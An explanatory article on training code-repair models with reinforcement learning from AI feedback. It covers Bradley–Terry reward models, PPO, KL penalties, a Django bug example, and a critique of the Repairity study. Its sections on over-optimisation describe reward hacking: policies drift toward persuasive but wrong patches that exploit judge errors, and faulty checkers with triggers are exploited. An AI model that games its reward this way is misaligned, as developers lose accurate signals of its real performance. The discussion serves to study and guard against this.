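# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback for code: reward models trained on language-model judgements of patches

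## How a model can be trained on another model's judgements of code

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the judgements of another language model. The model in training writes many outputs, the second model grades or compares them, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. In software engineering, the outputs are usually patches, which are sets of changes to existing code meant to fix a bug or resolve a reported issue. In the fullest form of the method, developers collect a batch of judgements, train a separate model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

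Judging a patch by reading it takes little compute and doesn't require a working copy of the software. But the model being trained learns from a reward model's prediction of a language model's opinion, and its scores can rise without its patches improving.

### One bug and two patches

A small bug in Django, a Python web framework, illustrates what different ways of checking a patch can detect. Marshall (2019) reported it in *Query.resolve_lookup_value coerces value of type list to tuple*. The function `resolve_lookup_value` prepares the values that a program wants to look up in a database. If the program passed in a list, the function returned a tuple, another basic sequence type in Python. This broke exact-value searches on database fields that depend on the type they receive. Marshall wrote that the function should return the same type it takes in.

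One candidate fix, Patch A, rebuilds the sequence in its original type using `type(value)(...)`. This is essentially the fix that Django's maintainers merged three days after the report. Patch B, a hypothetical alternative, returns a list if it receives a list and an ordinary tuple otherwise.

When the bug was reported, Django's test suite did not catch it. An earlier change by Brown had introduced the bug, even though that change included a test and a reviewer had approved it. Marshall submitted a patch without a test and asked for advice on how to write one. If someone adds a test that inputs a list and checks that the output is also a list, the old code fails and both patches pass, so the suite cannot show whether A or B is better.

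A human reviewer can draw on knowledge of the project that no test contains. One Django contributor agreed on the ticket that the framework should not change sequence types unnecessarily, because doing so causes subtle bugs. Another thought the approach was fine if it came with proper tests. A reviewer who had both patches might prefer A because it is shorter and follows Marshall's rule exactly, or might ask how either patch handles a more unusual kind of sequence. Such review takes time from the few people who know the code.

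The judge is a language model that is given the issue and the two patches and prompted to choose the better one. Tang, Klein and Bissyandé (2025), in *Boosting Open-Source LLMs for Program Repair via Reasoning Transfer*, used such a judge to train a repair model named Repairity. Their criteria were whether a repair properly fixes the bug, is efficient, is easy to read, and changes only what it must. Patch A does well on all of these, at least on a quick reading, so a judge can prefer one patch even when the two tie on the tests. But the judge never runs the code, and in the simplest set-up it is given only the issue and the changed lines, without the surrounding code.

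### The models and the training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the patches it might write. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers normally fine-tune the model on examples of good work, which produces the *starting model*. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on solutions from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning behind them. They kept only solutions that passed their tests.

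Claude 3.7 Sonnet then served as the *judge*. The starting model wrote several repairs for each problem, and the judge compared them two at a time. Its verdicts became training data for a *reward model*, in this case the much smaller CodeLlama-7B. A reward model takes a problem and a patch and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that, in as many pairs as possible, the patch the judge preferred gets the higher number. It can then score thousands of new patches without further calls to the judge. Outside training, developers can also use it to pick the highest-scoring of n sampled patches, which is called best-of-n selection.

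The number is a *proxy reward*. The developers want better patches, but training maximises the number instead. To find out whether the patches are improving, the developers need an *independent measure*, a check of quality that training does not optimise, such as held-back tests or expert review.

Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes patches, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of patches that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Tang and colleagues used, makes these changes in small steps and clips each one to limit how much any single batch of patches can change the policy.

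Many small steps can still take the policy far from the starting model, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's outputs diverge from the starting model's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on patches that the starting model wrote, so its scores for very different patches are extrapolations. If training moves the policy far enough from the starting model, the proxy reward may keep rising while the independent measure falls, which is known as *over-optimisation*.

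### From human preferences to judgements of code

The method first used human judges, and that version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which behaviour was better. Rewarding every action by hand would have taken far too much of people's time, so they fitted a reward function to the comparisons and trained the policy against it. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models that answer written requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI's researchers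 trained a reward model on the rankings and then optimised against it with PPO, adding a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the human labels. To train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless, they had a language model compare pairs of responses according to roughly ten written principles, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness. The steps after labelling were the same as in RLHF, and the researchers named the variant RLAIF.

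Researchers were late to apply this method to code, mainly because they could already use test results as a reward. Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, use unit tests, which run small pieces of a program and compare the results with the expected ones, because a program can be almost identical in wording to a correct one and still not work. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) still listed rewards for style and readability as a direction for future research. *FALCON* (2024) combined test results with a model's grades for coding style, on a scale from −1 to 2, and used the grades directly in training, without a reward model. A year later, Repairity used the full sequence of judge, reward model and PPO.

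### Reasons to replace tests with judgements

The most practical reason to train on a model's judgements is that running the code takes work. An *execution-based* reward comes from running the patched program, usually against tests, and every project needs its own environment for this. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps: building a software image, sorting out the project's dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and read the results. Automated pipelines for this work succeed on only a limited share of projects. Many private, corporate and older codebases have no reproducible environment or no adequate test suite. An *execution-free* reward needs none of this setup because it comes from a model that reads the patch without running it.

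Having a model judge patches by reading them is also cheap compared with the alternatives, and costs less than review by a human expert. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), one model explored a project and wrote a checklist of what a good fix must do, and a judge then marked patches against it. The checklist cost 25 US cents for a typical issue, and marking each patch cost about half a cent.

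A pass or fail result is also coarse. Two failing patches may each satisfy a different part of what the issue asks for, but the overall result doesn't show this. If every patch that the policy samples for a hard issue fails, they all earn the same reward, and the training algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue for reward models partly on the ground that a score can be more fine-grained than a test result. Tests can also reject valid patches. Gerek and colleagues note that some benchmark tests do this because they depend on details of the original fix.

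Tests cannot measure some qualities of code. No test fails because a variable has a misleading name, or because a patch rewrites forty lines to repair two. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than 50 papers and find that correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete within a single reward. Tang and colleagues wanted a judge that could tell an excellent repair from one that merely works.

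The case for using model judgements is good for readability and where no usable tests exist. It is much weaker for the correctness of code that already has a sound test suite, because a model that only reads a patch can respond to how it looks. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes execution-free checks as sometimes less reliable and sensitive to style. Masud and colleagues advise developers to base rewards on test results wherever patches are testable and to add preferences only as a supplement. They give Repairity as an example of the opposite arrangement, where tests mainly filter the fine-tuning data and a learned preference provides the reward.

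### The chain from real quality to the policy

In the full method, information about quality reaches the policy through a chain:

real quality → judge → reward model → policy

The judge reads the text of a patch and gives a verdict. The reward model generalises from a limited sample of those verdicts, and its scores are the only feedback the policy receives. Other methods change or remove some of these steps. RLHF uses people as judges. Training on test results replaces both the judge and the reward model with a test suite, whereas Zeng and colleagues train a model to predict test results and reward the policy with its predictions. *FALCON* rewards the policy directly with the judge's grades for style.

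Any link in the chain can fail while the others hold, and the reward curve alone doesn't show which one failed, so developers need a separate check at each link. The common description of a policy "fooling" a reward model or a judge doesn't imply intent, because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, for whatever reason. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. A KL penalty slows the drift towards such behaviour, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the starting model already made or show which link has failed.

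The policy may learn to write patches that the reward model scores highly but the judge would mark down if shown them. For example, if the better patches in the judge's comparisons happened to have longer comments, the reward model may give credit for long comments in themselves, and the policy may learn to write them around poor fixes. Developers can detect this by having the judge assess a fresh sample of the policy's patches and comparing its verdicts with the reward model's scores. They can then retrain the reward model on the new verdicts. Christiano and colleagues did the equivalent with people. They continued to collect comparisons during training, which kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

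New verdicts do not help if the judge itself is mistaken, because they only train the reward model to copy the judge more exactly. Gerek and colleagues give the example of a patch that changes the inputs a function expects but leaves old calls to that function in place. The patch may read well, but the program breaks when it reaches one of those calls. If the judge approves such patches, a reward model that copies it perfectly will approve them too. Tests that played no part in the training can expose this failure. However, when Gerek and colleagues looked into cases where their scores and the tests disagreed, they found that some of the disagreements came from tests that did not match the task. When the judge approves patches that the tests reject, the judge may be wrong, but somebody has to read a few of those patches before blaming it.

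Finally, a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, as Patch A was. Wrigley's *Upgrading 2.2>3.0 causes named tuples used as arguments to __range to error* described a project that searched for values within a range by passing Django a named pair, a two-item tuple whose positions have names. This worked in version 2.2 but crashed in version 3.0. The merged fix kept the type, as Marshall had asked, but it tried to build the named pair from one object when Python required two. A maintainer remarked that this use "wasn't tested or documented". Patch B, the clumsier of the two, would have avoided the crash by turning the named pair into an ordinary tuple.

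The same bug is among the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a patch counts as successful if the designated tests pass. Tang and colleagues present it as one of Repairity's successes. The model wrote a patch with `type(value)(...)`, which they call functionally equivalent to the official fix. If it is, it also breaks named tuples. The existing tests can't expose a failure of this kind, so finding it takes an expert's review, new tests by someone who did not write the patch, or ordinary use. Review can miss it too. Django's reviewers approved both the change that introduced the list bug and the fix that broke named tuples, and the second fault came to light when Wrigley upgraded a project. A policy trained purely on test results has the same weakness, so this failure counts against relying on tests as much as against relying on a judge.

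## The training procedure and why its reward can be pushed too far

For each issue, the judge compares every pair of the starting model's patches, so four patches make six comparisons. It picks a winner in each, and the reward model has to turn these results into scores.

### From verdicts to scores

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for rating competitors from the results of their matches. It assumes that every patch has a hidden score, and that the chance of patch A beating patch B depends only on the gap between their scores:

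P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score the reward model gives patch A for the issue. The logistic function σ turns the gap between the two scores, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the model predicts a 0.69 probability that the judge will prefer A.

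Training then lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the judge prefers A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 using natural logarithms. If it prefers B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes harder on the two scores, raising B's and lowering A's. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss to train OpenAI's models to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a number. Tang and colleagues use the same loss for patches. When the judge gives grades rather than picking a winner, developers can train the reward model to predict the grade, for example by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual grades.

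The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 fit the verdicts exactly as well as scores of −3.0 and −3.8. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that adding any constant to the scores of all the answers to one problem leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So pairwise verdicts cannot record that both patches are wrong. If one patch crashes and the other quietly returns the wrong rows from a database, the judge still picks one, and its verdict looks like any other. A high score means that a patch would probably beat its rivals on the same issue, but the patch may still not work.

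The missing constant does not hold training back either, because Rafailov and colleagues also prove that it does not change the policy that training aims for. When every patch for a hard issue fails its tests, a test-based reward gives the algorithm no reason to prefer one patch to another. A pairwise reward still makes the most appealing failed patch more likely. Grades avoid this in principle, because a judge can give all the patches a zero, but a zero then has to mean the same thing across issues.

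The judge's verdicts carry information about the size of the gap between two patches' scores. If the judge picks patches like A over patches like B four times in five, the best-fitting gap is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. If it picks A every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always lowers the loss. The size of the gap then depends on incidental things such as how long the reward model trained.

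### From scores to small changes in the policy

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe writing text as a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. Everything is known except the reward, which has to be learned from data. The reward model usually scores only finished outputs, so a patch of 300 tokens receives a single score, and the algorithm has to work out how much each token contributed to it.

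PPO does this with a second learned predictor, the value function V, which estimates from a half-written patch what the finished one will score. Stiennon and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model. The *advantage* of a token is how much better things turn out after it than the value function expected. The standard estimate comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

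Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the text before token t, and rₜ is the reward that arrives with that token, which is zero until the last token if we ignore the KL penalty. Each δ is a prediction error, equal to the reward just received plus the new prediction minus the old one. The discount γ shrinks rewards that arrive later, and developers often set it to 1 for finished texts. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value function V. With λ = 0, only the immediate error counts, so the estimate is steady but wrong wherever V is wrong. With γ and λ both 1, the sum is the final score minus V(sₜ). For example, if V predicted 1.3 when the patch was half written and the finished patch scores 2.0, the next token gets an advantage of 0.7. This estimate isn't affected by V's errors, but it varies a great deal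 from sample to sample.

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise this average over the sampled tokens:

average of min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ )

The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, so it starts at 1. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a token that started at probability 0.10 with a positive advantage gains nothing more from this batch once its probability reaches 0.12, and with a negative advantage the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.08. If an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, for example by making a token with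 a negative advantage more likely, the min selects the unclipped term, which keeps the full incentive to reverse the change.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any penalty, which is worse than no training, and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2.

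Clipping limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. A token that starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with every batch passes 75% after 24 batches. The version of PPO with a KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues also tried doesn't prevent this either, because it measures the distance from the previous policy. The penalty that matters for over-optimisation measures the distance from the starting model, and developers put it into the reward:

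R(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

For a given issue, π(y) is the probability that the current policy writes patch y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a patch is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model, the penalty subtracts 2.3β from its reward. The average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own patches is the KL divergence, so the algorithm maximises mean reward minus β times this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the patches on which the reward model was trained and, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, stops it from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

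### Where the penalised objective leads

The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula. For one issue, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) ]

with the sum running over every possible patch. Rafailov and colleagues solve it by defining a new distribution:

q(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(y) makes the π₀ terms cancel, leaving

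J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and q are the same distribution. So the best policy is q, which multiplies each patch's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that for some issue the starting model writes three kinds of patch. Half are correct, and the reward model scores them 2.0. Another 49% are plainly wrong and score 0. The last 1% are wrong but persuasive, with a confident explanation and tidy code, and the reward model scores them 2.5. The formula gives these policies:

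| Penalty strength | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.03 |
| β = 1 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1.79 |
| β = 0.5 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 1.99 |
| β = 0.2 | 80% | under 0.1% | 20% | 2.10 |
| β = 0.1 | 25% | under 0.1% | 75% | 2.37 |

The reward model helps a lot at first. Going from the starting model to β = 1 removes most of the plainly wrong patches and raises the share of correct ones from 50% to 86%. That share peaks at about 93%, when β is just under 0.5. At lower values of β, hardly any plainly wrong patches remain, so the policy can earn more reward only by replacing correct patches with persuasive but wrong ones. The mean reward rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show where the policy began to get worse.

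The odds of any one output against another change by a factor of e^(score difference/β), a relation that *GARDO* (2025) sets out in work on image generators. Persuasive patches start with odds of 1 to 50 against correct ones and score 0.5 higher. That difference multiplies their odds by 1.65 at β = 1, which barely matters, but by 148 at β = 0.1.

The KL penalty still applies at β = 0.1, but it is small. Persuasive patches have become 75 times as likely as they were, which lowers the reward for each by 0.1 × log 75, or 0.43. Correct patches have become half as likely, so the same term raises their reward by 0.07. After these adjustments both kinds have a reward of 2.07, so shifting more probability from correct to persuasive patches would not improve the objective.

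An ordinary accuracy test would not have given much warning. When the starting model generates random pairs of one correct and one wrong patch, the reward model picks the correct one 98% of the time, because persuasive patches are so rare. It almost never does so on the same kind of pair from the policy at β = 0.1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines separate distributions for the outputs on which the reward model trains and the outputs that the policy produces. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), similarly notes that fitting the observed preferences well does not guarantee that a reward model is a safe target.

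The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the policy could represent any distribution. Real runs stop earlier, but a long run with a weak penalty can still pass roughly through the rows of the table in order, improving first and then getting worse. Later experiments have measured curves of that shape.

#### Why β needs a scale

The rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so multiplying every score by ten while leaving β at 1 gives the bottom row of the table. A published value of β therefore can't be interpreted without the spread of the reward model's scores, ideally among patches for the same issue. Tang and colleagues report a β of 0.1, which would be a strong constraint if typical patches for an issue differed by 0.05 points and a very weak one if they differed by 5. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't always determine the spread of scores, so two reward models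 that rank every pair identically can need very different values of β.

*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports this problem in a model trained to summarise Icelandic court decisions. The policy soon learned to write empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, while the reward and the KL divergence both rose sharply. The researchers rescaled the reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training, and the runs became stable, though slow. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the optimum, but dividing by the standard deviation does, because it has the same effect as multiplying β by that number.

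### Errors in the judge and errors in the reward model

The three-patch example doesn't show where the inflated 2.5 came from. The judge may have favoured persuasive patches, or the reward model may have generalised badly from sound verdicts. Usually both models are imperfect, and their errors combine.

Suppose the judge picks the better patch in 80% of pairs and the reward model agrees with the judge in 85%, the figure Tang and colleagues report for theirs. If the reward model's disagreements are independent of the judge's errors, it agrees with a correct judge in 68% of pairs (0.80 × 0.85) and disagrees with a wrong one in 3% (0.20 × 0.15), so it picks the better patch in 71%. A developer who reads "85% accuracy" in a paper as how often the model picks the better patch would therefore overestimate it by 14 points.

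However, independence is a strong assumption. The reward model would be right 95% of the time if it differed from the judge only where the judge was wrong, but 65% of the time if it differed only where the judge was right. The better case is conceivable because, when a judge's verdicts are randomly inconsistent, the reward model averages many of them, and the average can be more reliable than any single verdict.

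This is also why random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a judge picks the better patch in four comparisons out of five, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the patches look like, then with enough verdicts the reward model still scores the better patch higher, by about 1.4. The noise shrinks the gap and the policy learns more slowly, but it learns in the right direction. No way of writing a patch makes a favourable mistake more likely, so the algorithm can't learn to exploit the mistakes. A judge that is right in 98% of comparisons but is always misled by a confident explanation looks far better on a benchmark, yet it produces the result in the bottom row of the table.

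Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers fit this account. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with checkers that could wrongly accept answers when a particular trigger was present. With one trigger, "python", training collapsed if the error occurred every time. At 80%, training was badly delayed, and one run started to collapse before recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Using the trigger then earned 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

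*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, adds that a systematic error is fairly harmless if the policy can't turn it into reward. In one case, tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward. The share of wrong programs accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected. The synthesis also gives a rough scale for judges: those at or below 81% accuracy made a policy worse than when it started, and those at or above 92% improved it. These results come from particular experiments, and by the argument above no single accuracy figure could serve as a general threshold, but they suggest that a judge at 80% leaves little margin.

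Exploitable errors are also self-reinforcing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a pass-or-fail checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automated checks such as tests.) The reward is the share of answers that the checker accepts. If that share rises from 60% to 70% while the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 49% even though the reward has increased.

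Moya and colleagues trace the growth of accepted errors to two forces. First, the policy trains on its own samples, so the more accepted errors it writes, the more they contribute to each update. Second, learning to write correct patches changes how often the policy writes accepted errors, though this effect is less predictable. If the features that separate correct patches from rejected ones are even more pronounced in accepted errors, learning to write correct patches also makes accepted errors more likely. For example, correct patches might tend to come with clear explanations, and persuasive wrong ones with even clearer explanations. Learning to write correct patches can also make accepted errors less likely, and if this effect is strong enough, they decline overall.

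They also prove that better logging can't reveal the errors. A complete record of the run, including the prompts, answers, rewards and policy parameters, would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. The proof assumes only that the reward comes from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the truth, so it also applies to a fixed reward model. Somebody has to add outside information by checking some of the accepted answers. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction computed from such checks reversed the trend.

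How well human labels correct the judge depends on which outputs people check. In the three-patch example, an expert who reviews 100 patches from the starting model has a 37% chance of not seeing a single persuasive one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study nearly the same situation, a judge that is accurate on typical outputs but overrates a few rare bad ones. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value means strong optimisation.) In their simplified model, correcting the judge with labels on the starting model's outputs takes more labels the rarer the bad outputs are. They propose optimising against the uncorrected judge first, then labelling outputs drawn from the resulting model, with extra weight on the less likely ones. The number of labels this takes doesn't depend on how rare the bad outputs were at the start.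 In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels on the starting model's outputs left the reward hacking in place, while labels chosen by their method reduced it.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

A stronger penalty would have rescued the three-patch policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a mathematical answer to whether a sufficiently strong penalty always would. It defines the proxy reward U as the true quality V plus an error X, and the outcome depends mostly on how X behaves at its extremes.

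The penalty grows only logarithmically with an output's rarity under the starting model. Making an output common incurs a penalty of up to 13.8β if the starting model writes it one time in a million, and up to 27.6β if it writes it one time in a trillion. If the largest errors grow no faster than this as outputs get rarer, the penalty can offset them. Such errors are *light-tailed*, and the normal distribution is an example. If the largest errors outgrow every multiple of the logarithm, they are *heavy-tailed*, and the penalty cannot offset them.

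Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have arbitrarily high mean reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting model. If one output in a million scores 1,000, a policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time gains 10 points of mean reward at a divergence of about 0.08. If one output in ten billion scores 100,000, a policy that writes those 0.01% of the time gains the same 10 points at a divergence of about 0.001. This second policy is almost indistinguishable from the starting model, and nearly all its patches are as good or bad as before. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, the extra reward brings no extra quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

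Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality itself is light-tailed and has no ceiling. The formula for the optimum makes this plausible. The factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), and when the error X is independent of quality V, e^(X/β) reweights good and bad outputs alike, so quality improves as if the reward had contained no error.

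They also examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest ones, and those sequences were extremely unlikely to occur. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while diverging by more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and neither model judged patches. Developers can still rule out the catastrophic case by bounding the reward, and a judge's grade on a fixed scale is already bounded.

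So the main worry for graded patches is probably that the reward's error depends on quality, rather than that it has heavy tails. In the three-patch example, the scores are bounded and a single kind of patch still ruins the policy, because the error occurs only in wrong patches. The error in a persuasive patch is part of what makes it persuasive. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a little dependence is enough to cause failure. Quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs but noisy, though right on average, for everything in between. Selecting ever higher rewards then brings quality back to the starting average, because the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that other researchers have measured in reward models with apparently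 light tails. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A trained reward model or a live judge

Developers could skip the reward model and have the judge grade every patch during training. With the figures used earlier, and assuming independent errors, this would raise the reward's accuracy from 71% to 80%. Grading 200,000 patches in a training run would cost only about $1,000 at the half cent per patch that Gerek and colleagues paid for marking. Comparisons would cost more, since comparing every pair among eight patches takes 28 calls. Each training step would also have to wait for the judge's answers. A small reward model on the developers' own machines returns a score almost at once, and they can rerun the training with different settings without paying for the judgements again.

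As the policy changes, it writes kinds of patch that were rare or missing in the reward model's training data, and the 85% agreement with the judge no longer applies to them. A live judge applies the same general knowledge to every patch. It may still be worse at judging unusual ones, but it doesn't have to extrapolate from a few thousand verdicts as the reward model does.

Retraining the reward model is the usual remedy, and it seems to work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained it between rounds of PPO to correct for the change in the policy's outputs. This beat ordinary PPO on an independent measure, even when ordinary PPO used its best penalty strength. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model that adapted continually to the current policy's outputs sped up training and led to a higher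 true reward. Neither experiment used code or compared a reward model with a live judge. Retraining also takes money and time, as Dandapanthula and colleagues point out, because each round needs a new batch of labels and another training run. The labels, at least, are cheap when a language model is the judge.

The two arrangements also expose the policy to different errors. A trained reward model gives the same patch the same score every time, so the policy can learn to exploit even a random error from fitting. A live judge that samples its answers may approve a bad patch once and reject it the next time, which makes such an error hard to exploit. But if the judge is consistently swayed by confident explanations, the policy trains directly on that weakness, which a reward model might have failed to learn.

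## Studies that trained a reward model on AI judgements of code

The fullest test of the method on real software is Repairity, which Tang and colleagues published in June 2025. They reported that the PPO stage raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues their model resolved from 47.6% to 62.7%. The reward at that stage used only a small model's predictions of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet would prefer, and no test results. If the gain is real, a policy can learn to write working patches more often using the judgements of a model that never runs them.

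Researchers at Apple tried the same sequence a year earlier with a much smaller model. Another 2024 project, CodeUltraFeedback, tuned a model on an AI judge's ratings without a reward model or PPO. Its results come closer than Repairity's to showing over-optimisation on code.

### How the researchers trained Repairity

Tang and colleagues wanted their open Qwen model to match Claude. After fine-tuning, the model wrote three repairs for each problem, sampled with enough randomness to differ. Claude judged the repairs on correctness, efficiency, readability and how little of the code they changed. Claude wrote about 670 tokens per call, so it evidently reasoned about the repairs before judging them.

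The paper describes these verdicts as comparisons of two repairs at a time, but in the prompt it prints, Claude is told to rank all the attempts from best to worst. A ranking of three repairs always gives three consistent pairs, whereas separate comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Counting such cycles would have given a rough measure of how noisy the judge was. The paper also gives no weights for the four criteria, so it was left to Claude whether to rank a clumsy repair that works above a tidy one that doesn't.

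The researchers trained the CodeLlama reward model on the pairs for three epochs, then ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and the usual clipping. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, at a very low rank of 4. The PPO stage took about 4.5 GPU-hours.

The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved at the first attempt, with Claude's own scores for comparison.

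| Benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | After PPO | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (issues in Python projects) | 38.2 | 47.6 | 62.7 | 62.3 |
| BigCodeBench (code completion) | 30.8 | 31.7 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 88.8 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Defects4J (bugs in Java projects) | 64.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

PPO raised scores more than fine-tuning did on every benchmark except Defects4J. On two of them the finished model scored higher than its judge, although Claude reached 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified when it had additional tooling. A policy can outperform its judge because picking the best of three repairs can be easier than writing a good one, and the policy only has to produce more consistently the repairs it could already write some of the time.

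The fine-tuning data had been filtered with tests, but the table reports fine-tuning and PPO separately, and the gain in the PPO column came from the AI judgements.

### How reliable the gains are

It is unclear how many problems these percentages are based on. Tang and colleagues limited their fine-tuning data to 20% of each benchmark's size. They also describe splitting the data into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The test portion has 75 issues if the split covered all 500 in SWE-bench Verified, or 15 if it covered only the 20%.

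A model tested once on all 500 issues can only score a multiple of 0.2%. The scores of 38.2% (191 issues) and 47.6% (238 issues) fit, but 62.7% falls between 313 and 314 issues. Solving 47 of 75 issues would give 62.7%, but no whole number of successes out of 75 gives either of the other two scores. So the researchers either tested different versions of the model on different sets of issues or averaged several runs, and the main paper mentions neither.

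The uncertainty in the headline result depends heavily on the size of the test set. The standard error of a 62.7% score is about 2.2 points with 500 issues, 5.6 with 75 and 12.5 with 15. For two separate samples of 75 issues, the standard error of the difference between the models would be 8 points, so the 15-point gain is just under two standard errors. Testing both models on the same issues normally makes the comparison more precise, but the researchers would have to publish per-issue results to show by how much. Their procedure includes significance testing, but the results section reports none.

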